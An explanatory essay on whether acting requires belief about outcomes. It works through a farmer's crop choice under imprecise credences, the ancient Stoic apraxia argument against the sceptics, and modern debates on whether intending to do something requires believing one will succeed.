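# Whether Acting Requires Belief About Outcomes, and Whether Imprecise Credences Permit Action

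## Acts, outcomes and degrees of belief

Philosophers have long asked whether action requires belief, and decision theory, the formal study of choice, has given the question a modern form. Ancient critics of scepticism held that a person who suspends all belief, including belief about what an act will bring about, cannot act. Some modern writers go further and hold that anyone who acts, or at least anyone who acts rationally, must assign definite probabilities to the possible results or behave like someone who does. The question matters most for people who have little evidence, because they still have to choose. A doctor who cannot identify an illness, for example, must still choose between treating the patient and waiting.

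### A farmer's choice

Suppose a farmer has one field and four kinds of seed, and must sow one before anyone can know whether the season will be wet or dry. The numbers below measure how good each harvest would be for the farmer.

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-season crop | 20 | 0 |
| Dry-season crop | 0 | 20 |
| Hardy crop | 8 | 8 |
| Weak wet-season crop | 12 | 1 |

The rows are the acts open to the farmer. The columns are states, which are ways the world might be that the farmer does not control. An outcome is what results from an act in a given state, so a failed harvest is the outcome of sowing the wet-season crop in a dry season. Thoma's survey *Decision Theory* traces this layout to the statistician Leonard Savage. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and each act must lead to exactly one outcome in each state.

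The table's two columns are a simplification, since rain can also come late or all at once. Savage wanted the states to include everything that might matter to the agent, and he called a problem described this fully a "grand world" problem. Actual people solve "small world" problems, which lump many possibilities together. According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that a person may rationally rely on the small version to the extent that she has good reason to expect the full version to give the same answer. A farmer who works from the table above is therefore trusting that nothing outside it would change the choice.

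The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the agent's own objective, such as income or food for a household. Utility need not be proportional to the harvest's weight or price, since a second tonne of grain may matter much less than the first. Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters, so setting the worst harvest at 0 is a convention. The hardy crop's 8 means that the farmer values its harvest as much as a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the best harvest and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, because 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8.

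Real farmers face similar choices. In *Man Against his Environment*, Gould (1963) set out the payoffs of five crops for farmers in Jantilla, Ghana. Yams scored 82 in wet years and 11 in dry ones, hill rice 30 and 71, and maize 61 and 49. Maize was the safe choice, and if wet and dry years are equally likely, it also has the highest average of the three, at 55, compared with 50.5 for hill rice and 46.5 for yams. The hardy crop in the invented example is safe too, but its payoff of 8 is below the average of 10 for both the wet-season and dry-season crops at the same odds.

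### Belief, credence and expected utility

To fully believe a proposition is to take it to be true. A farmer who fully believes that the season will be wet sows the wet-season crop, since 20 is the highest number in the column for a wet season. Most people have weaker opinions about next season's weather, thinking rain likely or doubtful without taking it as settled.

Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. On the traditional theory, a credence is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainty that the proposition is true and 0 means certainty that it is false. A rational person's credences also obey the laws of probability, so if the farmer's credence in a wet season is 0.7, the credence in a dry one must be 0.3. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) summarises this theory and then defends a version of it.

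Credences and utilities together yield the expected utility of an act, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(act) = p(wet) × utility if wet + p(dry) × utility if dry

If the farmer has a credence of 0.7 in a wet season, the wet-season crop has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14. The expected utility of the weak wet-season crop is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.7, that of the hardy crop is 8, and that of the dry-season crop is 6. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the farmer should sow the wet-season crop.

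### Credences without a single number

The calculation needed the figure 0.7, and the farmer may have no such figure. A farmer new to the district, with only a few seasons' hearsay and two neighbours who disagree, might be able to say only that the probability of a wet season is between 0.2 and 0.7. This is an imprecise credence, a degree of belief given by a range or a set of probabilities. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of a person whose credence that it will snow in London is between 0.1 and 0.4 for a New Year's Day some years off, and between 0.01 and 0.05 for Midsummer's Day.

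The usual formal device is a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent the person's opinions. The farmer's set contains one function for each probability of a wet season from 0.2 to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. According to Mahtani, whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the person, and where the functions conflict there may be no answer. Every function in the farmer's set gives a wet season a probability of at least 0.2, so the farmer's credence is at least 0.2. Some functions make rain more likely than drought and others make it less likely, so there is no fact about which of the two the farmer thinks is more likely.

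A credal set holds more information than a list of ranges. Suppose the farmer's credence in a wet season runs from 0.2 to 0.7 and the credence in a wet season with floods runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The ranges overlap, but if every function in the set gives a wet season with floods the lower number, the farmer definitely thinks it less likely than a wet season with or without floods.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing a person who has a precise credence but cannot identify it from a person whose opinion is itself indeterminate. The farmer's opinion is indeterminate, so the range contains no precise credence that introspection could reveal.

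Each crop's expected utility now varies with the probability of a wet season:

| Crop | Expected utility if p(wet) = 0.2 | Expected utility if p(wet) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-season crop | 4 | 14 |
| Dry-season crop | 16 | 6 |
| Hardy crop | 8 | 8 |
| Weak wet-season crop | 3.2 | 8.7 |

The dry-season crop has the highest expected utility at one end of the range and the wet-season crop at the other, so maximising expected utility no longer picks out a crop. The wet-season crop still beats the weak wet-season crop throughout the farmer's range, because it does so at every probability of rain above one ninth. Theorists have proposed several decision rules for agents in this position, and the rules differ in which crops they permit the farmer to sow.

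### Why thin evidence might call for imprecision

Carr distinguishes a psychological case for imprecise credences from a normative one. The psychological case is that human minds are too coarse-grained for exact credences, since there is typically no real difference between a person with a credence of 0.8 and one with a credence of 0.8000000000000001. Defenders of the more ambitious normative case hold that even a thinker with unlimited cognitive powers should sometimes have imprecise credences, because the evidence supports nothing more precise.

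Elga (2010) gives the best-known example in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, though he rejects the conclusion that others draw from it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and an onlooker must judge how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. The onlooker has no statistics about such bags and no symmetry that would justify dividing credence evenly. Any exact answer looks arbitrary, and more computation would not help. Levi, Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley, among others, infer that a precise credence would be a mistake here because it would express a more definite opinion than the evidence warrants.

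A further argument concerns how much evidence a person has, rather than what the evidence supports. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes two urns of black and white balls. Someone has counted the balls in one urn and found that exactly half are black, but knows nothing about the proportion in the other. Asked for the probability of drawing black, many people would answer one half for both urns, although there is far more evidence for the first answer. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence its weight, which a single probability does not represent. With credal sets, the counted urn gets exactly 0.5, and the unknown urn gets a range that may stretch from 0 to 1.

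Following the economist Daniel Ellsberg, experimenters have found that many people would rather bet on the counted urn, whether the winning colour is black or white. Someone with precise credences who maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences. They would have to think black less likely from the unknown urn than from the counted one, and white less likely too, yet for each urn the two probabilities must add up to 1. Defenders of precise credences can reply that such credences do reflect the weight of evidence in how they respond to new evidence, since a run of black balls would shift a person's credence about the unknown urn a good deal and leave the credence about the counted urn unchanged. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that does not justify preferring one bet to the other now.

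Those who accept imprecise credences disagree about whether evidence can require them. Mahtani reports that Joyce thinks it can, so that a person with slight evidence about snow on a distant day would be irrational to settle on 0.35. Others think imprecise credences are merely permitted. Carr denies that they are ever required and thinks the farmer should adopt a precise credence while remaining unsure whether it is the right one. Carr argues that if the farmer's evidence doesn't single out 0.45, it doesn't single out 0.2 and 0.7 as the ends of a range either, so the range is arbitrary too. This objection has force against anyone who thinks the evidence dictates exact endpoints, but less against someone who treats the endpoints as a rough model of a vague opinion. Carr replies that modelling that vagueness properly leads back to a precise view.

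### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan that acting requires belief runs together three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while doubting the others.

One claim, which does not involve probabilities, is that nothing counts as an act unless the agent has some belief about its results. Its best-known source is the philosopher Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Davidson held that an action is explained by a desire paired with a belief about how the action would satisfy it. A man goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. If a sack splits and seed spills across the field, a crop may come up, but the farmer has not sown it. On this claim, a farmer who scattered seed by hand with no belief connecting seed to harvest would be in much the same position.

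Another claim is that anyone who acts behaves as if they had a probability for each relevant state. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by the odds at which the person will bet, and later writers extended the idea to all kinds of choices. An observer who sees the farmer sow the wet-season crop can describe the choice as that of someone who puts the probability of rain at one half or more. The as-if claim can hold even if the farmer has never thought of a number, because it concerns only whether conduct fits the model.

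The remaining claim is that a person needs a credence, and perhaps a precise one, to act rationally. Hill divides the standard view into two theses. The first is that rational belief takes the form of a single number for each proposition, in accordance with the laws of probability. The second is that a rational agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility given those numbers. Elga's thesis is about belief, though he defends it with an argument about betting: "Perfect rationality requires one to have sharp degrees of belief." He does not say that people with imprecise credences are unable to act. His thesis also does not imply that the evidence fixes one correct number, so it allows two farmers with the same evidence to have different precise credences, such as 0.3 and 0.6.

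The last two claims are different. A farmer might have a credence of exactly 0.3 in a wet season but sow the wet-season crop out of habit. He would then have the precise credence that rationality supposedly requires, but behave like someone with a different one. Thoma draws the same distinction between the interpretive use of decision theory, which is to work out people's attitudes from what they do, and its normative use, which is to judge whether they acted rationally.

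### Four strengths of belief

How demanding these claims are depends on what counts as belief. On the strongest reading, a person must believe that the act will succeed, so a farmer who sows the wet-season crop must take it as settled that a good harvest will follow. Some philosophers of action require something close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which a person who does something intentionally must believe that she is doing it, and stricter views on which she must know it.

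A much weaker belief is that the act might succeed. The farmer does not rule out a good harvest, but may think a bad one more likely. Many people plant crops, apply for jobs or buy medicine with this weaker belief.

A person may instead believe that the act has a given probability of success. This belief is more informative than the belief that the act might succeed, but weaker than the belief that it will. The probability can be a single number or a range, such as the farmer's 0.2 to 0.7.

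Finally, a farmer may know only which outcomes are possible, as set out in the first table above, and have no view about how likely either season is. Thoma mentions a usage that reserves the word "ignorance" for agents who cannot assign probabilities to the states. In terms of credal sets, this farmer's credence in a wet season ranges from 0 to 1. The farmer can still see from the table that the hardy crop yields 8 whatever the weather, and can apply maximin without any probabilities. Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best.

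Two people can therefore seem to disagree about whether action requires belief when one uses "belief" to mean confidence of success and the other uses it to mean some idea of what could happen. The farmer with the range from 0.2 to 0.7 does not fully believe that the wet-season crop will succeed, but does believe that it might. The farmer also knows what the crop would yield in either season and has an opinion about how likely a wet season is, though a single number cannot express it.

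## The ancient argument that suspending belief makes action impossible

The best-known ancient argument that acting requires belief came out of a dispute between two schools in Athens. The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in about 300 BC, held that some impressions are so clear and exact that they could not be false, and that a wise person accepts no others. Arcesilaus, who became head of Plato's Academy in about 268 BC, argued that for any true impression, there could be a false one exactly like it. One egg looks just like another, and a dream can be as convincing as waking life. If he was right, no impression meets Zeno's standard, and by Zeno's rule a wise person should suspend judgement about everything. The Stoics answered that someone who did this would be unable to act. Historians call this the apraxia argument, from the Greek word for inaction.

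### The Stoic account of action

The Stoics explained human action in four stages: impression, assent, impulse and movement. Thorsrud, in *Arcesilaus and Carneades*, illustrates them with a hot bath. A person first has an impression of the bath as something to enjoy. She assents to the impression, accepting it as true. She then has an impulse to get in, which moves her into the water unless something stops her. *Scepticism and action* (2010) treats assent to such an impression as identical with the impulse, while other accounts treat the assent as its cause. On either account, a person who withholds assent has no impulse.

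The Stoics held that other animals act without first assenting to an impression. As Pineda-Pérez (2018) explains in *Las respuestas académicas a la objeción de apraxia*, a lion that sees its prey has an impression that hunting suits its nature, and the impulse to hunt follows at once. Human beings can examine an impression before they accept or reject it. The Stoics based responsibility on this power, holding that a person deserves praise or blame for an act because she could have refused her assent.

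Assent in this sense is a demanding kind of full belief. Allen (2022), in *Radicalism and Moderation in the New Academy*, stresses that it has no degrees and that a person who assents treats the question as settled. That person cannot sincerely assent to "the ship will arrive" and add that, for all they know, it will not.

### The argument in steps

The argument that a sceptic cannot act at all runs as follows:

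1. A human being acts only when an impulse moves her.
2. A human being has an impulse to do something only if she assents to an impression that it is the thing to do.
3. To assent to an impression is to believe that it is true.
4. The sceptic believes nothing.
5. Therefore the sceptic never acts.

A sceptic who walks to the market does not refute this argument, because a Stoic would say that he must have assented to something and is therefore not the sceptic he claims to be. In some ancient stories, Pyrrho of Elis comes close to fitting the argument's conclusion. The biographer Diogenes Laertius reports that Pyrrho trusted his senses so little that friends had to keep him from cliffs, carts and dogs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* treats such stories as probable inventions. Diogenes also passes on a report that Pyrrho took ordinary care in daily life,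 and says that he lived to be ninety.

The Stoics had another argument, which grants that a sceptic might move about but denies that he could do so wisely:

6. A person acts rationally and lives well only if she is guided by knowledge of what is good and bad.
7. The sceptic has no such knowledge.
8. Therefore the sceptic cannot act rationally or live well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) cites Plutarch for the charge of total inaction and Sextus Empiricus for the charge about living well. A sceptic must answer both, because showing that people can act without assent does not show that they can act sensibly.

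### Arcesilaus: impulse without assent

Arcesilaus denied premise 2, that a human impulse requires assent. He wrote no philosophical works, but Plutarch defends him in *Adversus Coloten*, an essay against the Epicurean philosopher Colotes. Plutarch argues that people cannot help receiving impressions, and that an impression of something that suits their nature moves them towards it directly. Action therefore needs only an impression and an impulse, and assent adds only the chance of being wrong.

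Plutarch imagines an opponent asking why the sceptic goes to the bath rather than the mountain, and why he walks to the door rather than into the wall when he wants to go out. Plutarch replies that the bath appears to the sceptic to be a bath, and the door appears to be a door. Suspending judgement removes only his opinions and leaves his senses as they were.

This reply extends the Stoics' own theory of animals to human beings. If a lion can hunt without assenting to anything, the Stoics must explain why a person could not eat or bathe in the same way. Pineda-Pérez quotes an ancient report that two later Stoics, Chrysippus and Antipater, insisted that there is no impulse without assent and accused their opponents of relying on fictions. But this insistence only repeats premise 2. The Stoics' better objection concerns responsibility. As Thorsrud puts it, if impressions push people into action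 without any judgement, their actions are no different in kind from those of other animals. Arcesilaus can accept this and still have shown that the sceptic can act.

Plutarch's examples are also easy, because only one thing in each attracts the sceptic. A man who wants both to bathe and to reach the market before it closes has two impulses, and the account of the bath and the door does not explain how he chooses between them.

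For such choices Arcesilaus offered a guide that he called the reasonable (*eulogon*). According to Sextus, he argued that happiness comes from practical wisdom, which lies in right actions, and that a right action is one that has a reasonable justification once someone has done it. So a person who attends to the reasonable will act rightly and be happy. Arcesilaus's argument is directed against premise 6, because it replaces knowledge with a reasonable justification.

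Arcesilaus defined right action the way the Stoics defined appropriate action, as an act that a person can reasonably defend. The Stoics thought ordinary people could perform appropriate actions, but that only a perfectly wise person could perform right ones. Some scholars conclude that Arcesilaus had no theory of action himself and was only showing the Stoics what followed from their own views. Even if they are right, the Stoics would still have to explain why a good life needs more than acts that a person can reasonably defend.

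It is more doubtful that the reasonable can guide someone who has no beliefs. The Stoics' example of a reasonable proposition was "I will be alive tomorrow". A healthy person has more reason to think it true than false, though it may turn out false. Thorsrud points out that this kind of justification is meant to support a belief, so Arcesilaus could not borrow it unchanged. Another difficulty is that the justification in the definition comes after the act, whereas someone choosing between the bath and the market needs help beforehand. On one sympathetic reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic reflects on the options until one strikes him as reasonable, then acts on that thought without believing that the act is right. This gives reason a role before the act, but it also makes the sceptic's state of mind look much like an opinion.

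### Carneades: acting on persuasive impressions

Carneades, who led the Academy about a century later, gave a fuller account of how a person can choose without certainty. He held that an impression is true or false because of its relation to its object, and persuasive or unpersuasive because of its relation to the person who has it. People cannot check directly whether an impression is true, but they can tell which impressions persuade them and act on those.

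Cicero's *Academica* (translated 1933) gives the standard example. A wise man boarding a ship does not know that the voyage will go as he intends. But if he is sailing the four miles to Puteoli with a reliable crew, a good helmsman and calm weather, it will seem probable to him that he will arrive safely, and he will go. Cicero adds that the Stoics are in the same position whenever they make a voyage, sow a crop, marry or have children. If acting wisely required knowing the outcome, the Stoics could not do these things wisely either.

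"Probable" translates *probabile*, Cicero's Latin for the Greek *pithanon*, "persuasive". Neither word refers to a number, though persuasiveness comes in degrees. Carneades also described degrees of testing, which he compared to questioning witnesses. In a small matter, or when time is short, a person may rely on a single persuasive impression, as a court might hear one witness. In a larger matter, she checks whether the impression fits with the others she has at the time. Where her happiness is at stake, she also examines the conditions of the judgement, such as the light, the distance and her own state of mind. For example, someone who sees a coiled object on the floor of a dim room may poke it to find out whether it is a rope or a snake.

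Carneades clearly rejected premise 6, since he thought that well-tested impressions could guide a sensible life without knowledge. His own students disagreed about whether following a persuasive impression counts as believing it, and therefore about which premise of the first argument he rejected. Clitomachus said that the wise man never assents, although he may answer "yes" or "no" by following what seems probable. On this reading, Carneades rejected premise 2 and replaced assent with a weaker attitude, approval. Metrodorus and Philo understood him to allow the wise man opinions, as long as the wise man remembers that they are only opinions. On their reading, he rejected premise 4, because the sceptic does have some beliefs.

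Thorsrud argues that persuasive impressions must involve belief. A person who finds an impression persuasive expects things to turn out accordingly and is surprised when they do not. When she pokes a coil to find out whether it is a snake, she wants the truth, and a more persuasive impression would be no use to her if it had nothing to do with the truth. Thorsrud contrasts a bettor who is convinced that a certain horse will win with an experimenter who merely hypothesises that a chemical will turn litmus paper red. The experimenter is not persuaded of either result and would not bet on one.

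That contrast supports Thorsrud's claim about persuasion, but it also shows that a person can act without being persuaded of a particular outcome. The experimenter dips the paper to find out what will happen. She presumably believes that the paper might turn red and that she will learn something from the test, but neither belief is a prediction that it will turn red.

Allen thinks Clitomachus and his rivals differed less than their vocabulary suggests. In his view, a follower of Clitomachus could approve as wide a range of views as a sceptic who allowed opinions, and with as much conviction. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether to keep the Stoic ideal of assent as the standard for judging human opinions. Cicero complained that the Stoics had to affirm with equal assurance that it is daytime and that a crow's cry foretells the future. Academics could approve one claim more strongly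 than the other. By present-day standards, such approval is a belief, though one that stops short of certainty. Carneades's account therefore shows that people can act well without Stoic assent, but gives little support to the idea that they can do so without any beliefs.

### Sextus Empiricus: appearances, custom and need

Sextus Empiricus, a physician who probably lived in the second or third century AD, belonged to the Pyrrhonist school, named after Pyrrho. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he divides philosophers into those who think they have found the truth, those who say that nobody can find it, and those who are still looking. He counts Carneades in the second group and himself in the third. A Pyrrhonist sets arguments of equal strength against each other until he suspends judgement.

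Sextus says that the sceptic lives by appearances, guided by four things: his natural capacity to perceive and think, the pressure of feelings, the laws and customs of his country, and the skills he has learned. Hunger leads him to food and thirst to drink. He admits that honey appears sweet but suspends judgement about whether it is sweet by nature. He follows appearances as a boy follows his tutor, by not resisting.

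Sextus in effect denies premise 3, that to go along with an impression is to believe that it is true. The hungry sceptic goes along with the appearance that bread is good to eat without maintaining that it really is. Sextus also rejects premise 6, because custom and training let the sceptic live an orderly life without any theory of the good. Readers still disagree about whether the sceptic gives up every belief or only those that rest on philosophical and scientific theories. On the second reading, he still believes most of what his neighbours believe.

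Need and custom give the sceptic his ends, but he also has to choose means, and following appearances leaves room for a good deal of practical reasoning about them. If a thirsty man knows of two wells, Sextus can say that he goes to the one that appears nearer. Sextus can also appeal to experience, because he allows one thing to remind people of another they have often observed with it, as smoke reminds them of fire. A doctor who has seen a drug relieve fevers can give it to the next patient without a theory of why it works.

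Following appearances and custom leaves the sceptic less room to deliberate when appearances conflict or no custom applies. For example, the nearer well may have made some people ill, or a farmer may be offered seed that nobody in the district has sown. The sceptic must then decide how far to trust what he has seen and heard. If he trusts the sign that has proved more reliable, he is treating it as evidence about the well or the seed, and he is hard to distinguish from a cautious believer. If he merely waits to see which appearance moves him, he can still act, but he has not compared his options.

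### Hume's version

David Hume restated the ancient argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If everyone steadily followed Pyrrhonian principles, he wrote, all talk and action would stop, and people would lie in a stupor until hunger killed them. He thought there was no danger of this, because "Nature is always too strong for principle" and the first ordinary event would drive the sceptic's doubts away.

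Hume thus accepts that people without beliefs would not act, but denies that premise 4 describes any real person. Cicero's spokesman for the Stoic side had said something similar when he compared the mind to a balance that has to sink under weights. If true, this claim about human psychology explains why sceptics go on eating and talking, but it does not rule out Arcesilaus's suggestion that nature could move people to eat without first giving them a belief. Hume himself recommended a milder scepticism, whose followers Allen describes as people who hold views, avoid hasty ones and change their minds when new evidence comes in.

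### Full belief and degrees of belief

The ancient exchange gives strong reason to reject the view that an agent must fully believe that an act will succeed. Cicero's traveller has good reasons to board the ship to Puteoli, and he boards it without taking it as settled that he will arrive. The Stoics could accommodate this case. Diogenes Laertius reports that a king fooled the Stoic Sphaerus with wax pomegranates. When the king accused him of assenting to a false impression, Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to the claim that it was reasonable to think they were pomegranates. A Stoic traveller could likewise be certain that it is reasonable to expect a safe arrival, while leaving open whether he will arrive.

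The example of the voyage does not prove that anyone can act without full beliefs. The traveller may still have to fully believe that there is a ship at the quay, or that its crew is reliable. Arcesilaus claims that people can act without any beliefs, as does Sextus on the reading that leaves his sceptic none, but they have the most trouble explaining how a person deliberates.

The replies leave many more questions open about degrees of belief. Carneades lets people compare impressions by how persuasive they are, but he assigns no numbers and does not explain how to weigh persuasiveness against the stakes. A merchant may find it persuasive that the sea will stay calm and still keep his ship in port, because a storm would ruin him. Carneades would have him examine the weather more carefully, but that advice no longer helps once he has learned all he can.

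On other questions, neither answer seems persuasive. Cicero's example is whether the number of stars is odd or even, and he allows that the wise man will say he does not know. He does not say what the wise man should do if he has to bet on the answer.

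## What a person must believe in order to act intentionally

Many modern philosophers hold a view close to the Stoic one, that a person who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Others think that a little confidence is enough, or that she needs no belief in success. In this debate, a person succeeds if she does what she intends, including achieving any intended result. For example, a farmer who intends to raise a good crop succeeds only if the crop is good.

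### Four answers

From the most demanding to the least, the main answers are:

1. A person who intends to do something believes that she will do it.
2. She has some credence that she will do it, though perhaps not enough to count as believing it.
3. She does not believe that it is impossible.
4. She may intend to do it even if she is certain that she will fail.

Some philosophers who require full belief go further and say that an intention is a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. David Velleman regards an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true, because people want to understand themselves and so tend to do what they expect to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman objects that if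 expectations moved people in this way, someone who expected to trip over a step would have a motive to trip.

A more modest claim is that intending to do something entails believing that one will, although the intention and the belief are separate states. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, compares the intention to a planet and the belief to its star. A planet must orbit a star, but the star is not part of the planet. Clark also points out that a person who intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic has an unfulfilled intention, not a false one. But her belief that she would sleep in the parlour was false.

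### Why intention might require belief

One reason to think that intention requires belief is that people plan around their intentions. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, gives the example of a man who intends to visit New York next weekend. He assumes that he will be there, so he plans a walk in Central Park and a dinner with a friend, and the friend reschedules a run to make room. If intending to go includes believing that he will go, that belief provides the assumption his other plans depend on. Those who deny that intention includes belief must explain where the assumption comes from.

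People also seem to know what they are doing without observing themselves, as Elizabeth Anscombe argued in the 1950s. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) applies the point to the future. A woman wondering whether she will go to the park this afternoon considers whether she wants to go and whether she has promised to be elsewhere. A detective following her would instead consider that she goes every Wednesday. The woman settles the question by deciding, and it is natural to say that she then knows what she will do.

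Clark argues from the example of a man who opens a door with no idea that there is a cat behind it. The man may let the cat out, but he does not intend to. The example shows that he needs some idea of the result to intend it, which is less than believing that it will happen. If he suspects that there is a cat and hopes that it will run out, he can let it out intentionally without believing beforehand that he will.

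Another argument comes from how people talk about their intentions. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, recounts an exchange invented by Paul Grice. A man says he intends to go to a party, a friend replies that she will see him there, and he adds that he may not go. His last remark is as odd as it would be if he had said he believed he would go. Davidson answered that saying "I will do it" may imply belief even if intending to do it does not. Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, finds none of the arguments from planning, self-knowledge and speech compelling.

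Grice also raised a problem for the view that deciding is a way of forming a belief. People do not usually decide by weighing the evidence about what they will do, so on this view a decision would be a kind of licensed wishful thinking. He concluded that a person first wills the act and then infers, from this and her knowledge of her abilities, that she will do it. Velleman and Harman reply that she may form the belief without prior evidence if she knows that forming it will make it true. This reply is plausible for someone deciding to walk to the station, but it does not help someone who doubts that her intention will be effective.

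### The carbon copies and the bookshop

In Davidson's counterexample, a man writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, pressing hard to make ten copies. He does not believe that he is making ten, since the pressure may not reach the bottom of the stack. If ten legible copies come out, he has made them intentionally. In Alonso's version, which concerns intentions for the future, the man could intend today to make ten copies tomorrow without believing that he will succeed.

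Harman and Velleman reply that someone in this position intends only to try. But if the man intended only to try, he would have done everything he intended even if just three copies came out. He would more likely say he had failed, and press harder next time.

Michael Thompson replies instead that people can be doing things they never complete. A woman who steps off the kerb and is immediately hit by a car was crossing the road, though she never crossed it. Similarly, the man may know that he is making ten copies without knowing that there will be ten. This reply preserves his knowledge of what he is doing only by giving up the claim that he has a belief about the outcome. It is also harder to apply to an intention to do something next week, because nothing is under way yet.

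In Bratman's best-known case, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride straight back without thinking. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he will not. Even if we say he intends only to try, he still does not believe that he will try, because he may forget. His doubt is compatible with having decided to stop. He might tie a note to the handlebars, which makes sense only if he has already made up his mind and distrusts his memory.

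According to Speaks, Bratman still holds that a rational person's intentions must fit together into a plan consistent with her beliefs. It would be irrational for the cyclist to intend to stop while believing that he will not, but he has no such belief.

In another case, a person acts intentionally without having the matching intention. He plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and wants to win either of them by shooting its target. The games are linked, so if he hits both targets, both games will shut down and he will lose everything. Because each target is hard to hit, his best chance of winning is to shoot at both. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. Yet he had no more intention of hitting the first than the second, and he could not consistently intend to hit both. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither and was only trying to hit each. Other philosophers,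 including Richard Holton, would say that he has a partial intention to hit each target, on the model of partial belief. On either view, he does not need to believe of either shot that it will hit.

### Resolving to quit smoking

Marušić defends the link between commitment and belief by considering resolutions that are hard to keep. A smoker decides to quit, throws away her cigarettes, tells her friends she won't smoke any more, and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. She has read that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often eight to ten, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. Believing she will succeed would go against the evidence, but Marušić argues that without this belief her decision is not serious, because she has not settled what she will do.

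Marušić rejects two alternatives to the smoker's believing that she will quit. First, she might decide only to try. If trying means refusing cigarettes even when she badly wants one, she is likely to fail at that too. If it means refusing them only until she really feels like smoking, she has hardly decided anything. Second, she might settle for a moderately high credence that she will succeed. Marušić replies that someone with a credence of 0.66 that a train will be on time cannot sincerely assert that it will be, and he thinks that the same credence is too low for someone promising to stay with a spouse for life. He makes a parallel claim about decisions. He concludes that the smoker should believe that she will quit, provided that it is rational for her to decide to, because quitting is up to her and he thinks that the standards of practical reasoning apply to beliefs about what is up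 to oneself.

Marušić allows, at least for the sake of argument, that a person can decide to do something without believing she will do it. His condition therefore applies to serious decisions and not to every intention, and it is doubtful even for those decisions. A smoker who expects to be tempted may avoid the bars where she used to smoke and ask her friends not to give her cigarettes, while a smoker who felt sure of success might do neither. Marušić would say that someone who expects to fail has not settled what she will do, but these precautions suggest that she has settled what to aim at and is working out how to achieve it.

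### Some credence in success

David Pears and Kieran Setiya, who both sympathise with the idea that intention involves belief, responded to the carbon-copy example by requiring a weaker belief. Pears observed that people can intend to do things they consider extremely difficult, such as climbing Everest, and concluded that a person's credence in success may be very low, but not zero.

*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) quotes a version of Setiya's condition, under which someone who does a thing intentionally must believe that he is doing it, or at least be more confident that he is than he otherwise would be. Failing that, he must do it by means of other acts that meet the condition. The man with the carbon paper qualifies because he makes the copies by pressing hard, and he knows that he is pressing hard.

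In another of Setiya's examples, the agent is unsure even of his own movement. A patient recovering from paralysis tries to clench his fist behind his back while his hand is under anaesthetic. He may be clenching his fist intentionally without believing that he is. He may still be more confident that it is closed than he would be if he were not trying.

Alonso considers a credence threshold of 0.5, which is higher than Pears suggests. This would exclude Bratman's example of a person who is fully committed to a difficult rescue but agnostic about whether it will work. On a common view, an agnostic's credence lies between 0.33 and 0.66, so the rescuer might put the chance of success at 0.4. A threshold of 0.33 would include this rescuer but exclude a climber who intends to reach a summit and puts the chance at 0.1.

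Alonso's main objection, which applies wherever the threshold lies, is that the partial-belief view avoids the counterexamples but loses the explanation of planning that made the full-belief view attractive. Suppose the man who intends to visit New York has a credence of 0.4 that he will be there. His credence that he will not is then 0.6, so if nothing else mattered, he would do better to plan to spend the weekend at home repairing the garage door.

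How much he values each outcome may also matter. Suppose dinner in New York is worth 10 to him, the repair is worth 4, and either plan is worth nothing if he is in the wrong place. Planning the dinner then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and planning the repair has one of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so he should plan the dinner. But this explanation needs his valuations as well as his credence, and Alonso doubts that people have all the necessary attitudes, and combine them, every time they plan. He also thinks that someone who plans the dinner treats being in New York as fixed, which is different from thinking it 40 per cent likely. Alonso suggests that the man relies on being in New York without having to believe that he will be.

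He raises a similar problem about rationality. If intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, then a person who intends to do something she believes she won't do has contradictory beliefs, which explains why she seems irrational. On Pears's view, she may intend to do it with a credence of 0.3 in success and 0.7 in failure. If 0.7 is high enough for belief, her credences can be consistent even though she intends to do something she believes she won't do.

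Both objections concern what partial belief can explain, and neither settles whether everyone who intends to do something has some credence in success. Alonso reports that Davidson later agreed with Pears that everyone does, but held that this credence is a condition that makes the intention possible rather than part of the intention.

### Intending what one believes to be impossible

Kirk Ludwig denies even this condition. In *Trying the Impossible* (1995), he defends the claim that a person can intend to do something while believing that it has no chance of success, which he had also argued in an earlier article, *Impossible Doings*.

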